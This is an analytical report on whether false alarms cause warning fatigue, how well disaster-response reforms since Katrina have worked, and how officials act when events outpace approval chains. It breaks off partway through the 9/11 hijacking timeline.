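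Survey results are less consistent. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people within a month of 17 warning events, including tornadoes and false alarms. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, but the link was weak and only about 11 per cent of the households contacted took part.

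Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) report a large regional survey in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. People who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their beliefs about accuracy partly reflected the actual record of warnings and tornadoes where they lived. But the survey asked about a hypothetical warning, and people may respond differently to a real one.

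The clearest contrary result comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which reports four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in twelve south-eastern states. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether residents said they had acted on a past tornado warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 per cent said they would be more likely to second-guess it.

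### Why the studies disagree

A county's false alarm ratio is a crude measure of what its residents have experienced. The counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Roughly 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning, which gives a ratio of 100 per cent whether the county had two false alarms or twenty. Because the ratio distinguishes so poorly between counties, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

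Residents do not know the false alarm ratio either. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated it at 39 per cent on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened on a scale of 1 to 10, 65 per cent answered 1 or 2.

People also mean different things by a false alarm. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41 per cent described it as a reasonable warning that did not come true, 35 per cent as a warning issued without good cause, and 7 per cent as a malfunction or a test. A resident who sees a funnel cloud pass three miles away may find the warning useful even though the Weather Service counts it as false.

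This makes the findings of Trainor and colleagues hard to explain. The actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did but not how common they thought false alarms were. People may become slower to react without keeping count, or places with many false alarms may differ in some way the study did not measure.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, so theirs is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, but casualty figures cannot show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they were thinking, but only survivors can answer, and some may misremember or want to appear sensible.

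Some people who stay put have nowhere safe to go. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that hit southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. The survivors had followed the storms closely and kept reassessing the danger, even though the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day. Eleven of the 16 people killed were in two manufactured-home parks. Neither park had a storm shelter, and more accurate warnings would not have changed that. The interviews cannot show what the people who died had thought.

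Refusals to evacuate before hurricanes are also weak evidence of warning fatigue. Most people who have evacuated unnecessarily say they would evacuate again, according to research reviewed in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Some people stay because they think the evacuation order doesn't account for their own house or circumstances.

Together, the studies suggest that repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but they do not justify assuming that warning fatigue killed people in any particular disaster.

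### Fewer false alarms or better warnings?

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning only when they are more certain, but then they miss more real events. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this trade-off experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc's dissertation details what appears to be the same experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of $5,000 is $1,000.

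A computer advised each student when to salt, and the researchers set it to recommend salting at different probabilities of freezing for different groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing that triggered the advice | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average expected cost of students' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
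| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,020 |

Students with the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. But raising the trigger from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly improve students' decisions or their willingness to follow the advice. At 40 per cent, the computer missed most of the freezing nights, and students followed its advice less often.

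Telling the students the probability of freezing helped more. Among those whose computer used the 20 per cent trigger, adding it to the advice cut the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991, and they followed the advice more often.

Lim and colleagues cite the published version as evidence against a false alarm effect. It better supports the conclusion that a small cut in false alarms achieves little, since the group with the most false alarms did worse. But all the differences were modest, and the choices students make with imaginary money are a poor guide to how families decide whether to leave home. The false alarm ratios also ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent.

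A separate experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, supports the same conclusion. Firm recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the "cry wolf" effect than probabilities, because they implied a certainty the forecaster did not have. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

Giving people a probability can make them less likely to act when a disaster is unlikely but severe. In an earlier version of the road experiment, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17 per cent. When the chance was between about 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. Residents who hear that a dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing tonight might stay home, although that is more than enough reason to leave. An emergency manager would need to tell them to leave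 as well as give them the number.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that Weather Service forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. False alarms fell, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time. Simmons saw merit in the change. But his study with Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affect casualties by about the same amount, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives simply by trading warning time for fewer false alarms.

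### Who switches off phone alerts?

Americans can turn off every kind of emergency phone alert except national ones, according to The Conversation's *Nationwide test of Wireless Emergency Alert system could test people's patience* (2023). The federal government sent a national test alert in October 2023, and RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes a large survey taken immediately afterwards. About 91 per cent of Americans received the test, according to The Alerting Authority, a podcast on emergency warnings. Fewer would receive an ordinary flood alert, because people can turn those off.

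RAND found that 29.5 per cent of Texans had turned off at least one type of alert, the highest rate in the country and five or six times Vermont's, according to CBS News Texas' *The Amber Alert has a problem*. They most often turned off Amber Alerts, which ask the public to look for an abducted child. Texas issued 54 of these in 2024, while California, in second place, issued 16. Texas sent most of them to the whole state, so a phone in El Paso could sound for a child missing some 800 miles away.

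People who turned off Amber Alerts seemed more likely to turn off other alerts, including weather warnings. States that had issued more Amber Alerts also had higher opt-out rates. This correlation is the best evidence that irrelevant messages lead people to turn alerts off, but the states may differ in other ways that explain it. The 29.5 per cent figure includes people who turned off only Amber Alerts and would still receive a flood warning.

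Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist who studies warnings, told Congress that researchers do not know whether fatigue makes people opt out of alerts. In *Opting Out* (Sutton and Wood, 2025), emergency managers and members of the public said they were worn down by alerts that come too often, do not concern them or are badly written. These are their own explanations, and the study did not track whether they later switched their alerts off.

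Badly written alerts are common. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025) reports that only 8.5 per cent of the phone alerts sent between 2012 and 2022 gave all five things a recipient needs: who sent the message, what the danger is, where it is, when it will arrive and what to do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has raised the maximum length from 90 characters to 360, but many agencies still send 90-character messages. To join the federal system, an agency needs only one employee to take a two-hour course and one to show that they can send a test message, which may consist of the word "test" three times.

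Even people who keep their alerts on may not know what a sound means. One woman told CBS News Texas that people might have acted differently on the night of a weather emergency if they had known the alarm was not just another Amber Alert.

### Officials who discount warnings or hold them back

There is much less research on officials. The closest parallel comes from hospitals, where computers warn staff about problems such as drug interactions. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that many irrelevant alerts had made them suspicious of alerts in general. An emergency manager who receives dozens of flood watches a year could come to feel the same, and security teams now face large numbers of alerts about software flaws. But inaction alone does not prove fatigue. The OpenAI staff who did not escalate an alert in June 2026,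 for example, could have misjudged it even if they had never seen one before.

Officials who believe a warning may still hesitate to pass it on. Mackie (2016) argues in *'Deaf Ears'* that they may play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. If most people tolerate false alarms fairly well, as the survey evidence suggests, this fear could do more damage than the fatigue itself. When an official waits an hour for certainty, everyone in the danger area has an hour less to act, including the people who would have left at once.

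LeClerc notes that forecasters tend to warn too often, because people usually judge a missed storm more harshly than a false alarm. Officials also face pressure in the other direction, because ordering an evacuation is more disruptive and dangerous than issuing a forecast. Businesses close, hospitals have to move patients and some people may be hurt on the roads. A mayor may therefore be more reluctant to order an evacuation than a forecaster is to issue a warning.

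### Was fatigue to blame in four recent emergencies?

Warning fatigue can explain a resident's death only if a clear warning arrived in time and the resident ignored it because of previous warnings. In Hawaii, Lahaina, Los Angeles and Texas, the documented problems arose before residents had a clear, timely warning to ignore.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones across the state, saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The FCC's investigation found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message used in the drill included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert reported hearing the phrase but not the word "exercise", and believing that the attack was real. The software prompted the officer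 to confirm the alert but did not require a second person to approve it.

The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. It had practised sending warnings but had no prepared message for a false alarm, and its staff consulted FEMA about which type of alert to use. Governor David Ige learned within minutes that there was no missile, but he was slow to say so on Twitter and later admitted that he had not known the account's password. Warning fatigue played no part, because the problem was that people believed the alert.

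**Lahaina, 8 August 2023.** The scare could have made people in Hawaii doubt later alerts, but many people in Lahaina received none. More than an hour after the fire flared up again that afternoon, the county sent a phone message ordering evacuation. By then, power was out and mobile service was failing. The county never sounded the outdoor sirens. Herman Andaya, who ran Maui's emergency agency, said afterwards that residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have fled uphill, towards the fire.

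Andaya worried that people would respond to the siren by doing the wrong thing, which is almost the opposite of warning fatigue. The worry was reasonable because a siren gives no instructions, although the state's own guidance listed wildfires among the sirens' uses. The county could have addressed the problem years earlier by teaching residents to check for instructions when a siren sounded, or by installing sirens that could broadcast speech.

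Maui's officials may also have discounted the forecast. The National Weather Service had warned of dangerous fire conditions days ahead, and the investigation for the state attorney general found little sign that officials had prepared for them. Warning fatigue could explain this, but inexperience could explain it equally well, because Maui's officials had never faced a fire that destroyed a town.

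The Eaton Fire in Los Angeles County started soon after 6 p.m. on 7 January 2025. Residents of eastern Altadena received evacuation orders that evening, but the order for western Altadena did not go out until about 3:25 a.m., roughly nine hours after the fire began. Warning fatigue cannot have led western residents to ignore that order before it was issued. Almost all of those who died in the fire were on the western side. According to the McChrystal Group's review for the county, fire staff had suggested a wider evacuation at around midnight. The review blamed outdated policies, inconsistent practices and weak communications.

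On the afternoon of 9 January, the county meant to send an evacuation warning to one area near a different fire, but it went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million people. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but some phones received stray copies of the warning over the following days. A report by Representative Robert Garcia's office concluded that a technician had marked the right area but that the boundary had apparently failed to reach the federal alert system. The warning did not name a place, so people far from the fire could not tell that it was not meant for them.

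The mistaken alert came almost two days after the Eaton Fire began, so it cannot explain the late evacuation order in Altadena. It could have affected what people did next, and a county official pleaded with residents not to turn off their alerts. The wording of evacuation alerts may have added to the confusion, since Sutton and other researchers found that many people cannot tell an "evacuation warning", which means get ready, from an "evacuation order", which means leave now.

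**Texas Hill Country, 4 July 2025.** Fatigue is more plausible here, because the Weather Service did warn people. It issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July, a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. and a flash flood emergency, its most urgent alert, at 4:03 a.m. *What is 'alert fatigue' and how is it causing a big problem* (Kilander, 2025) reports that Texas also had the country's highest opt-out rate and that some residents had silenced their notifications. However, people who silence their phones every night to sleep are not necessarily tired of warnings. Other residents had no mobile service or did not have their phones with them.

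Local officials added little to the Weather Service's alerts during those hours. Kerr County could send its own messages through the federal phone system but did not use it as the river rose. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked dispatchers to send an alert through CodeRED, the county's local system, and was told a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received that alert about an hour later, and others reported getting it only after 10 a.m. KERA News (2025) reported that CodeRED reached only people who had signed up. In a national survey, 32 per cent of Americans said they had signed up for local alerts.

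The county's emergency coordinator later told state legislators about being sick in bed and sleeping until about 5:30 a.m. Nobody else had taken over watching the forecasts that night. The testimony describes a county with no one on duty to read the flood watch, not a case of warning fatigue, in which the coordinator would have read the watch and dismissed it as one of many.

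## Which reforms have improved later responses?

A reform can be shown to have improved disaster response only after a later emergency has tested it. If Kerr County paid someone to watch the forecasts every night, for example, it would not know whether the change worked until the river rose again. A reviewer has to establish what changed, which later emergency tested it, how that response went, and what else could explain the result.

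Hurricane Sandy is the best test of the reforms that followed Katrina. It came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October 2012, cut power to 8.5 million customers and contributed to fuel shortages around New York. But it was a much easier test than another Katrina would have been. State governments kept working, and FEMA (2013) counted just over 23,000 people in temporary shelters, compared with the 1.75 million it plans for in a catastrophe.

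FEMA also reviewed its own work, interviewing 215 people and analysing 2,641 survey responses from deployed staff. But it acknowledged that its performance measures mostly recorded what staff had done and how quickly, not whether survivors were better off.

### Sending aid before anyone asks

During Hurricane Katrina, federal agencies waited for requests from officials whose phones did not work. In response, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in 2006. The Act lets the federal government send urgent help without a specific request once the President has declared an emergency or major disaster. Federal officials must still notify the state and coordinate with it as far as they can.

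Before Hurricane Sandy arrived, FEMA had more than 900 staff, 892,000 litres of water, 561,000 meals and 183 generators in the region. The governors of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut requested major disaster declarations orally, and President Obama approved the first two within hours of landfall. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit of the first weeks, *FEMA's Initial Response in New Jersey to Hurricane Sandy* (2013), made no recommendations.

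The Act probably deserves only part of the credit. FEMA based its decisions about what to send partly on state requests, so Sandy hardly tested its power to act without them. Officials already had some of this power in 2005 under the catastrophic annex, which Chertoff never activated. The new law made waiting harder to justify, but the memory of Katrina also pushed federal leaders to act quickly in 2012.

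Early shipments also do little good if nobody can distribute them, as FEMA found in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

The Act also required FEMA to build a national preparedness system, in which each state sets targets for tasks such as restoring water and reports how many it can meet. In December 2025 GAO found that the states it examined could meet between 12 and 90 per cent of their response targets. A state that sets difficult targets will score badly, so the figures are a poor way to rank states, but they show that some still expected to fall well short nearly two decades after the Act.

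### Task orders written in advance

FEMA found that its pre-scripted mission assignments produced clear orders and avoided some delays during Sandy. But about 40 per cent of all assignments between 26 October and 20 November took more than a day to process. FEMA had to correct one order to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives four times. The Forest Service found that some orders were unclear and others conflicted with what the states had requested.

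Several agencies began work after a spoken instruction, before the written order arrived. This may have saved as much time as drafting assignments in advance. The 40 per cent figure covers assignments of every kind, so it cannot show how much faster the pre-scripted ones were.

FEMA's partners also could not see what others had requested, which led to uncoordinated orders. After the storm, FEMA began adding the status of each assignment to its crisis management software.

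Orders prepared before a disaster don't cover questions that nobody foresaw. Obama agreed that the federal government would temporarily pay the full cost of restoring power and providing emergency public transport, but local officials did not know which expenses counted. New Jersey received inconsistent answers about decontaminating a waste treatment plant in Newark. Some local governments hesitated to ask for help because they feared having to pay for it.

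The number of orders makes small delays matter. By August 2025, GAO reported, the response to Hurricane Helene alone had involved 1,017 mission assignments.

### One commander for the Guard and the Army

A dual-status commander leads both a state's National Guard, on behalf of the governor, and the active-duty troops sent to help it, on behalf of the President. GAO's *Civil Support* (2013) describes this as the "usual and customary" arrangement when both forces respond together.

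The military began using dual-status commanders at planned events in 2004. The Air National Guard has credited the arrangement with helping to unify the response to Katrina, but Louisiana's governor had refused it. Dual-status commanders were first used in an unplanned emergency during Sandy, according to Ryan Burke and Sue McNeil's *Toward a Unified Military Response* (U.S. Army War College, 2015). The Defense Secretary appointed them in five states for that response, according to *Sandy Response Reaffirms Value of Dual-status Commanders* (2013).

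In New York, Brigadier General Michael Swezey held the post. Burke and McNeil found through 20 interviews and two focus groups that the joint staff started work smoothly. Liaison officers in the main headquarters kept their commanders informed, and federal troops waited nearby in case New York needed them.

On 2 November, Northern Command told federal units to look for missions and "clean up paperwork later". The head of the Marine Corps told one unit to "get to New York City, go ashore, do good". Two days later, Marines landed on Staten Island and began clearing debris without Swezey's knowledge. A port authority official had apparently asked Marine headquarters directly for help. Some of the active-duty officers in the response had never heard of a dual-status commander.

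Swezey had authority over both the Guard and the active-duty forces in New York, so he could take control of the Marines the next day, and they kept working. This is the best evidence for the reform, because no officer had that authority during Katrina.

The heads of FEMA and Northern Command also praised the arrangement, though they were judging a response they had helped lead. In DVIDS's *Northcom, FEMA Build on Hurricane Sandy Response Lessons*, FEMA's head, Craig Fugate, credited it with bringing in resources "quicker".

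The arrangement worked less well across state lines, because each commander was responsible for one state. Northern Command improvised a "joint coordinating element" to connect the commanders in New York and New Jersey, but participants disagreed about whether it could give the commanders orders. GAO reported that the military's own reviews found that missions had gone ahead without a dual-status commander's approval.

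The military had already seen this gap in a national exercise in May 2011, which simulated an earthquake across eight states. Northern Command staff analysed possible solutions in March 2012, but their analysis was never approved, and Sandy struck seven months later.

### States lending to states

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact grew out of an agreement among southern states after Hurricane Andrew, and Congress approved it in 1996. It settles in advance who pays for borrowed staff, who is liable for their mistakes and whether their professional licences are valid in another state.

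Hurricane Katrina was the largest early test of the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, reports that states sent almost 50,000 Guard members and almost 20,000 civilians through the compact, and calls this the most striking example of successful large-scale coordination in the response. Moynihan attributes this success to reciprocity. A state that lends a rescue team expects to recover its costs and to receive help in its own next disaster. Federal agencies have less to gain from helping FEMA.

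States might well have sent many of those people anyway, since the whole country was watching New Orleans. But they could send Guard troops before finishing the paperwork because they had already agreed on how the costs would be paid.

Electricity companies have similar agreements. After Sandy, they sent more than 70,000 workers to the affected areas, in what FEMA called the largest such deployment ever.

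Mutual aid works only if the lenders have crews and staff to spare. When fire reached Laguna Beach, California, in 1993, many of the region's crews were already fighting two other large fires. States also differ greatly in what they can offer. Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says* quotes figures showing that state emergency management budgets range from about $440,000 to over $445 million, and staff from 20 to 1,800. The smallest agencies can borrow help but have little to lend. If federal support shrinks, more states will need to borrow from the same few large ones.

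### Why the Incident Command System suits firefighters

The Incident Command System has a longer record than any of these reforms. In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. According to Moynihan, crews from different agencies had no common terms, management methods or communications, and often worked at cross-purposes. The state's fire services designed the system to fix those problems. Commanders and the engine crews they borrow from other departments can now use the same words for equipment and jobs, and everyone works from one plan that the command staff update for each shift.

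*The Incident Command System* (Cole 2000) gathered the views of experienced California practitioners. As Moynihan summarises the results, incident commanders most valued the fixed chain of command, the shared terms and a structure that could grow or shrink with the fire. They thought the system was weaker at including private groups and officials from outside the fire service, especially those unfamiliar with it. These are opinions, but they come from people who had used the system on many fires.

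Moynihan found that the coordination problems of 1970 were largely absent from California's 1993 Laguna fire and 2003 Cedar fire. Both fires still caused great damage. The Laguna fire destroyed 441 homes and at one point burned 100 acres a minute. In southern California's 2003 fires, plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours, and the flames sometimes spread faster than responders could form a unified command.

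When central command broke down, crews acted on their own. Firefighters distinguished "independent action", which served aims they knew their leaders shared, from "freelancing", which could put other crews in danger. They could tell the two apart because they had common training. A review of the 2003 fires found that agencies that had trained their front-line crews in the system performed better before and after a unified command took over. San Diego's fire department had no officers with training or experience in the system when the Cedar fire entered the city.

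The system's effect is hard to isolate because California's fire services also gained experience and equipment over those thirty years, and there is no similar state without the system to compare with. But the improvement was in the kind of coordination the system was designed to provide, which is stronger evidence for it than a general fall in fire losses would be.

### The same system among strangers

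When the system became a national standard in 2004, state and local responders had to adopt it to receive federal emergency money. Moynihan notes that there was much less evidence for its use outside wildfires.

The response to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing suggests that it can work elsewhere. The fire chief led the rescue and the FBI ran the criminal investigation, with the rescue taking priority. FEMA had wanted to take control, but Attorney General Janet Reno told it to assist instead. The four local leaders who divided the work already knew one another, and three of them regularly played golf together.

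A state review called the response "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". But a review quoted by Donahue and Tuohy found that the command post had three separate locations in the first few hours, which weakened the system.

The response to the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Fire departments from Virginia and Washington, D.C., knew the Incident Command System and were asked to report to a staging point near the building. The Virginia crews did so and joined the command led by Arlington County's fire department. The Washington crews drove past the staging point and in effect set up their own command. Moynihan thinks this was most likely because the Virginia departments had strong working relationships with Arlington and Washington's did not.

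This is one pair of cases, and the Washington crews may have had other reasons, such as fear of another attack on their city. But both groups faced the same disaster and knew the same system, so neither the size of the emergency nor ignorance of the rules easily explains the difference.

In a broader study, *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre reached a similar conclusion after examining nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found that the Incident Command System worked best when its users belonged to a community, when the work was routine to them, and when few new groups or ways of working had emerged. They called it a "partial solution" and predicted that the federal government's attempt to use it in every disaster would probably not succeed as intended.

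Katrina seems to support the view that unfamiliarity between responders hurts coordination, but less clearly than the Pentagon response does. More than 500 organisations took part, and the storm destroyed the phones and offices they needed to coordinate. A disaster that large brings in more responders who don't know each other and also makes the rest of the response harder, so Katrina cannot show how much unfamiliarity mattered by itself.

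### Is the system at fault, or the training?

Supporters of the Incident Command System can reply that many agencies have adopted it only on paper. The managers interviewed by Donahue and Tuohy said each profession trained separately in its own version. Domestic Preparedness argues that agencies focus more on meeting the federal requirement than on whether people can do the jobs. It cites a Johns Hopkins University review that found deficiencies in how Baltimore trained for the system and used it during the unrest of April 2015. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) argues that revisions made as the system spread beyond wildfires allowed important management functions to wither.

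Sandy provides some support for this reply. On 8 November, FEMA had 33 division supervisors in New York and New Jersey, each managing operations in one area. Only 10 of them were among the 70 people FEMA had trained or was training for that job. FEMA also sent liaison officers to local leaders, and some local officials could not tell whether the supervisor or the liaison officer could approve a request. The results were better where people worked together from the start. In Nassau County, for example, federal, state and county officials wrote a joint action plan early in the response.

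Large disasters always attract people nobody expected, so more training would not remove Buck and colleagues' main objection. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the FBI issued more than 28,000 identification badges, and the Red Cross had more volunteers than it could handle. Construction companies were easier to include in the response because they organised themselves first and sent one representative.

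The two views lead to compatible advice. Agencies that can expect to work together should train together, since a shared manual was not enough at the Pentagon. They also need a simple way to bring in outsiders, such as a single desk that registers volunteers and assigns them to a trained team.

### Exercises that can shut a reactor

When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, the surrounding counties had plans to evacuate people within five miles of the plant, and had to improvise when federal officials raised the possibility of evacuating ten or twenty. Federal rules now require emergency plans for about ten miles around each nuclear plant. Every two years, the plant's staff and the surrounding state and local agencies carry out a full exercise, and FEMA grades the agencies. They must correct serious failings, and if they don't, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ultimately order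 the reactor to shut down.

Nuclear plant emergency exercises have consequences that most other exercises lack. A plant's owner could lose a great deal of money if the neighboring county cannot carry out its emergency plan, so the owner has a reason to help the county prepare. After the 2011 earthquake exercise, by contrast, the military could leave the gap in its command structure unresolved without penalty.

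No accident at a US nuclear plant since 1979 has required a mass evacuation, so whether graded exercises save lives hasn't been tested in practice. Participants also know the date in advance and aren't frightened for their families, as they might be in a real accident. A good grade shows that the agencies have working equipment and know their jobs, which is valuable but doesn't prove that an evacuation would succeed.

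### Learning from plane crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must respond to them in writing. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so fear of liability, one motive for vague reports in other fields, is weaker here. The Cyber Safety Review Board later applied parts of this model to hacking incidents.

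In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear problem. The other crew members had noticed the fuel running low but did not warn him forcefully enough, and ten people died. The National Transportation Safety Board urged airlines to teach captains to draw on their whole crew and to teach junior officers to speak up. United introduced such training in the early 1980s.

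In July 1989 an engine on another United jet broke apart and disabled the plane's hydraulic controls. The crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The crash landing killed 112 people, but 184 survived. The captain, Alfred Haynes, credited the training, though it was one of several reasons so many people lived. An off-duty instructor who happened to be on board helped work the throttles, and Sioux City's emergency services had rehearsed the crash of a large jet two years earlier.

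Fatal airline crashes became much rarer over the following decades. The board's work was only part of the reason, since better engines, collision warning systems and flight simulators also contributed. The board also depends on others to act. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The board found that the FAA already had data showing thousands of close encounters between planes and helicopters there.

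The National Transportation Safety Board's record is stronger evidence about preventing accidents than about responding to them, but it shows that organisations can act on lessons from others' failures, which disaster agencies have found difficult. The board investigates every major airline crash, its staff do not work for the organisations they investigate, and the public can see which recommendations the FAA has rejected.

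### Reforms that disappointed

The principal federal official was supposed to be the clear federal leader in a disaster, but in Louisiana during Katrina the post created a second federal leader. Moynihan reports that Florida refused to accept such an official for Hurricane Wilma in October 2005 and named its own governor incident commander. The Post-Katrina Act then barred the principal federal official from directing the federal coordinating officer or replacing the command at the scene, which removed the conflict by taking away most of the post's purpose.

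FEMA took a similar risk during Sandy. Four days after landfall, it placed one of its deputy administrators above the two federal coordinating officers, as "area coordinator" for New York and New Jersey. The deputy met with senior politicians, which gave the coordinating officers more time to run the response. But few people had heard of the role, and other federal agencies were unsure who could approve or deny requests for resources.

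New communications equipment has also fallen short when agencies have not agreed how to use it. A fire chief told Donahue and Tuohy, "We dump millions into hardware, but don't think about systems." For example, if two neighbouring counties buy compatible radios but never agree on a shared channel or on who may speak during a rescue, their crews will still be unable to coordinate, or will all talk at once.

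Local governments also have to keep paying for the equipment. When the federal government stopped funding satellite phones in Louisiana, many parishes gave theirs up, and some may have lost their only means of communication during Katrina. The evidence on equipment comes mostly from experienced managers' accounts, and no study compares counties that agreed on procedures with counties that did not.

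### What the successes have in common

The most successful reforms settled a specific question before the emergency, such as who pays for a borrowed rescue team or what a crew should call its equipment. The people involved also used the arrangement often, or expected to need one another again. California's firefighters, for example, practise theirs every fire season. Dual-status commanders had clear legal authority in 2012 but little practice in emergencies, which may be why that reform only partly worked.

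Reforms also need protection from later leaders. Federal officials tried to remove approval steps during Sandy, but in 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem added one by requiring her approval for contracts and grants over $100,000. Pre-written orders and mutual aid agreements are also of little use without staff who know how to carry them out. According to Inside Climate News, FEMA lost more than 4,300 employees in the last fiscal year, about 17 per cent of its workforce.

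| Reform | Later test | Result | What else could explain it | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal aid without a specific request | Sandy, 2012 | Staff and supplies in place before landfall | Governors had asked for help; leaders remembered Katrina | Moderate for early preparation, weak for the new power |
| Pre-written task orders | Sandy, 2012 | Clearer orders, but 40% of all assignments took over a day | Agencies also acted on spoken instructions | Weak |
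| Dual-status commanders | Sandy, 2012 | One commander absorbed a stray unit within a day; confusion across states | State governments were still working | Moderate within one state, weak across several |
| Mutual aid between states | Katrina, 2005 | Almost 70,000 people sent | National urgency | Fairly strong |
| Incident Command System among firefighters | California fires, 1993 and 2003 | Fewer of the coordination problems seen in 1970 | Thirty years of experience and new equipment | Fairly strong |
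| Incident Command System among strangers | Pentagon, 2001; Katrina, 2005 | Good where people knew one another, poor elsewhere | Size of the disaster; poor training | Mixed |
| Graded nuclear exercises | No real evacuation | Agencies practise and correct faults | Not applicable | Untested in an emergency |
| Independent accident investigation | Sioux City crash, 1989; later airline safety record | Better teamwork in the cockpit; fewer fatal crashes | Better aircraft and other training | Fairly strong for prevention, limited for response |
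| Principal federal official | Katrina and Wilma, 2005 | Rival federal leaders; Florida refused the post | Officials did not know the plan | None; it made command less clear |
| Equipment without agreed procedures | Several large incidents | Agencies still could not coordinate | Storm damage to networks | None, though the evidence is mostly managers' accounts |

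## What works when events move faster than officials can confer?

Most of the reforms after Katrina help officials who have hours or days to act. In some emergencies they have only minutes, which may be too few to reach everyone whose approval the plan requires. They can then shorten the chain of calls or rely on pre-authorised action, which is a step that officials or machines may take without further approval once a set trigger occurs.

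Official investigators have reconstructed in detail three emergencies that moved faster than officials could confer: the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the blackout of August 2003 and the stock-market crash of May 2010. All three led to reforms that later events tested.

### Four hijacked planes

In 2001 the FAA directed civilian air traffic, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) defended the country's airspace. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* describes how the FAA was supposed to get military help with a hijacking. A controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the report up through management to a coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for help, and the centre would seek approval from the Defense Secretary's office. The order would then go down through NORAD to a regional sector, which would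 launch fighters to follow the plane from five miles behind. The procedure assumed that the hijackers would not try to hide the plane or crash it, and that there would be time for each of these steps.

| Flight | First clear sign of trouble | Military first told | Crash | Warning of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 a.m.: a controller hears a hijacker on the radio | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center | 9 minutes |
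| United 175 | 8:55: a controller reports a suspected hijacking | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center | None |
| American 77 | 8:56: the plane vanishes from controllers' screens | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None |
| United 93 | 9:32: a hijacker says there is a bomb on board | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking only because controllers in Boston bypassed the procedure and phoned the north-eastern air defence sector directly. General Larry Arnold told the sector's commander to launch two fighters from Cape Cod and "we'd get permission later". They took off at 8:53, six minutes after the plane hit the north tower. An earlier call would probably not have saved the tower. If Boston had called at 8:25 and everything else had taken as long as it did, the fighters would have left at about 8:40, with under seven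 minutes to cover 153 miles.

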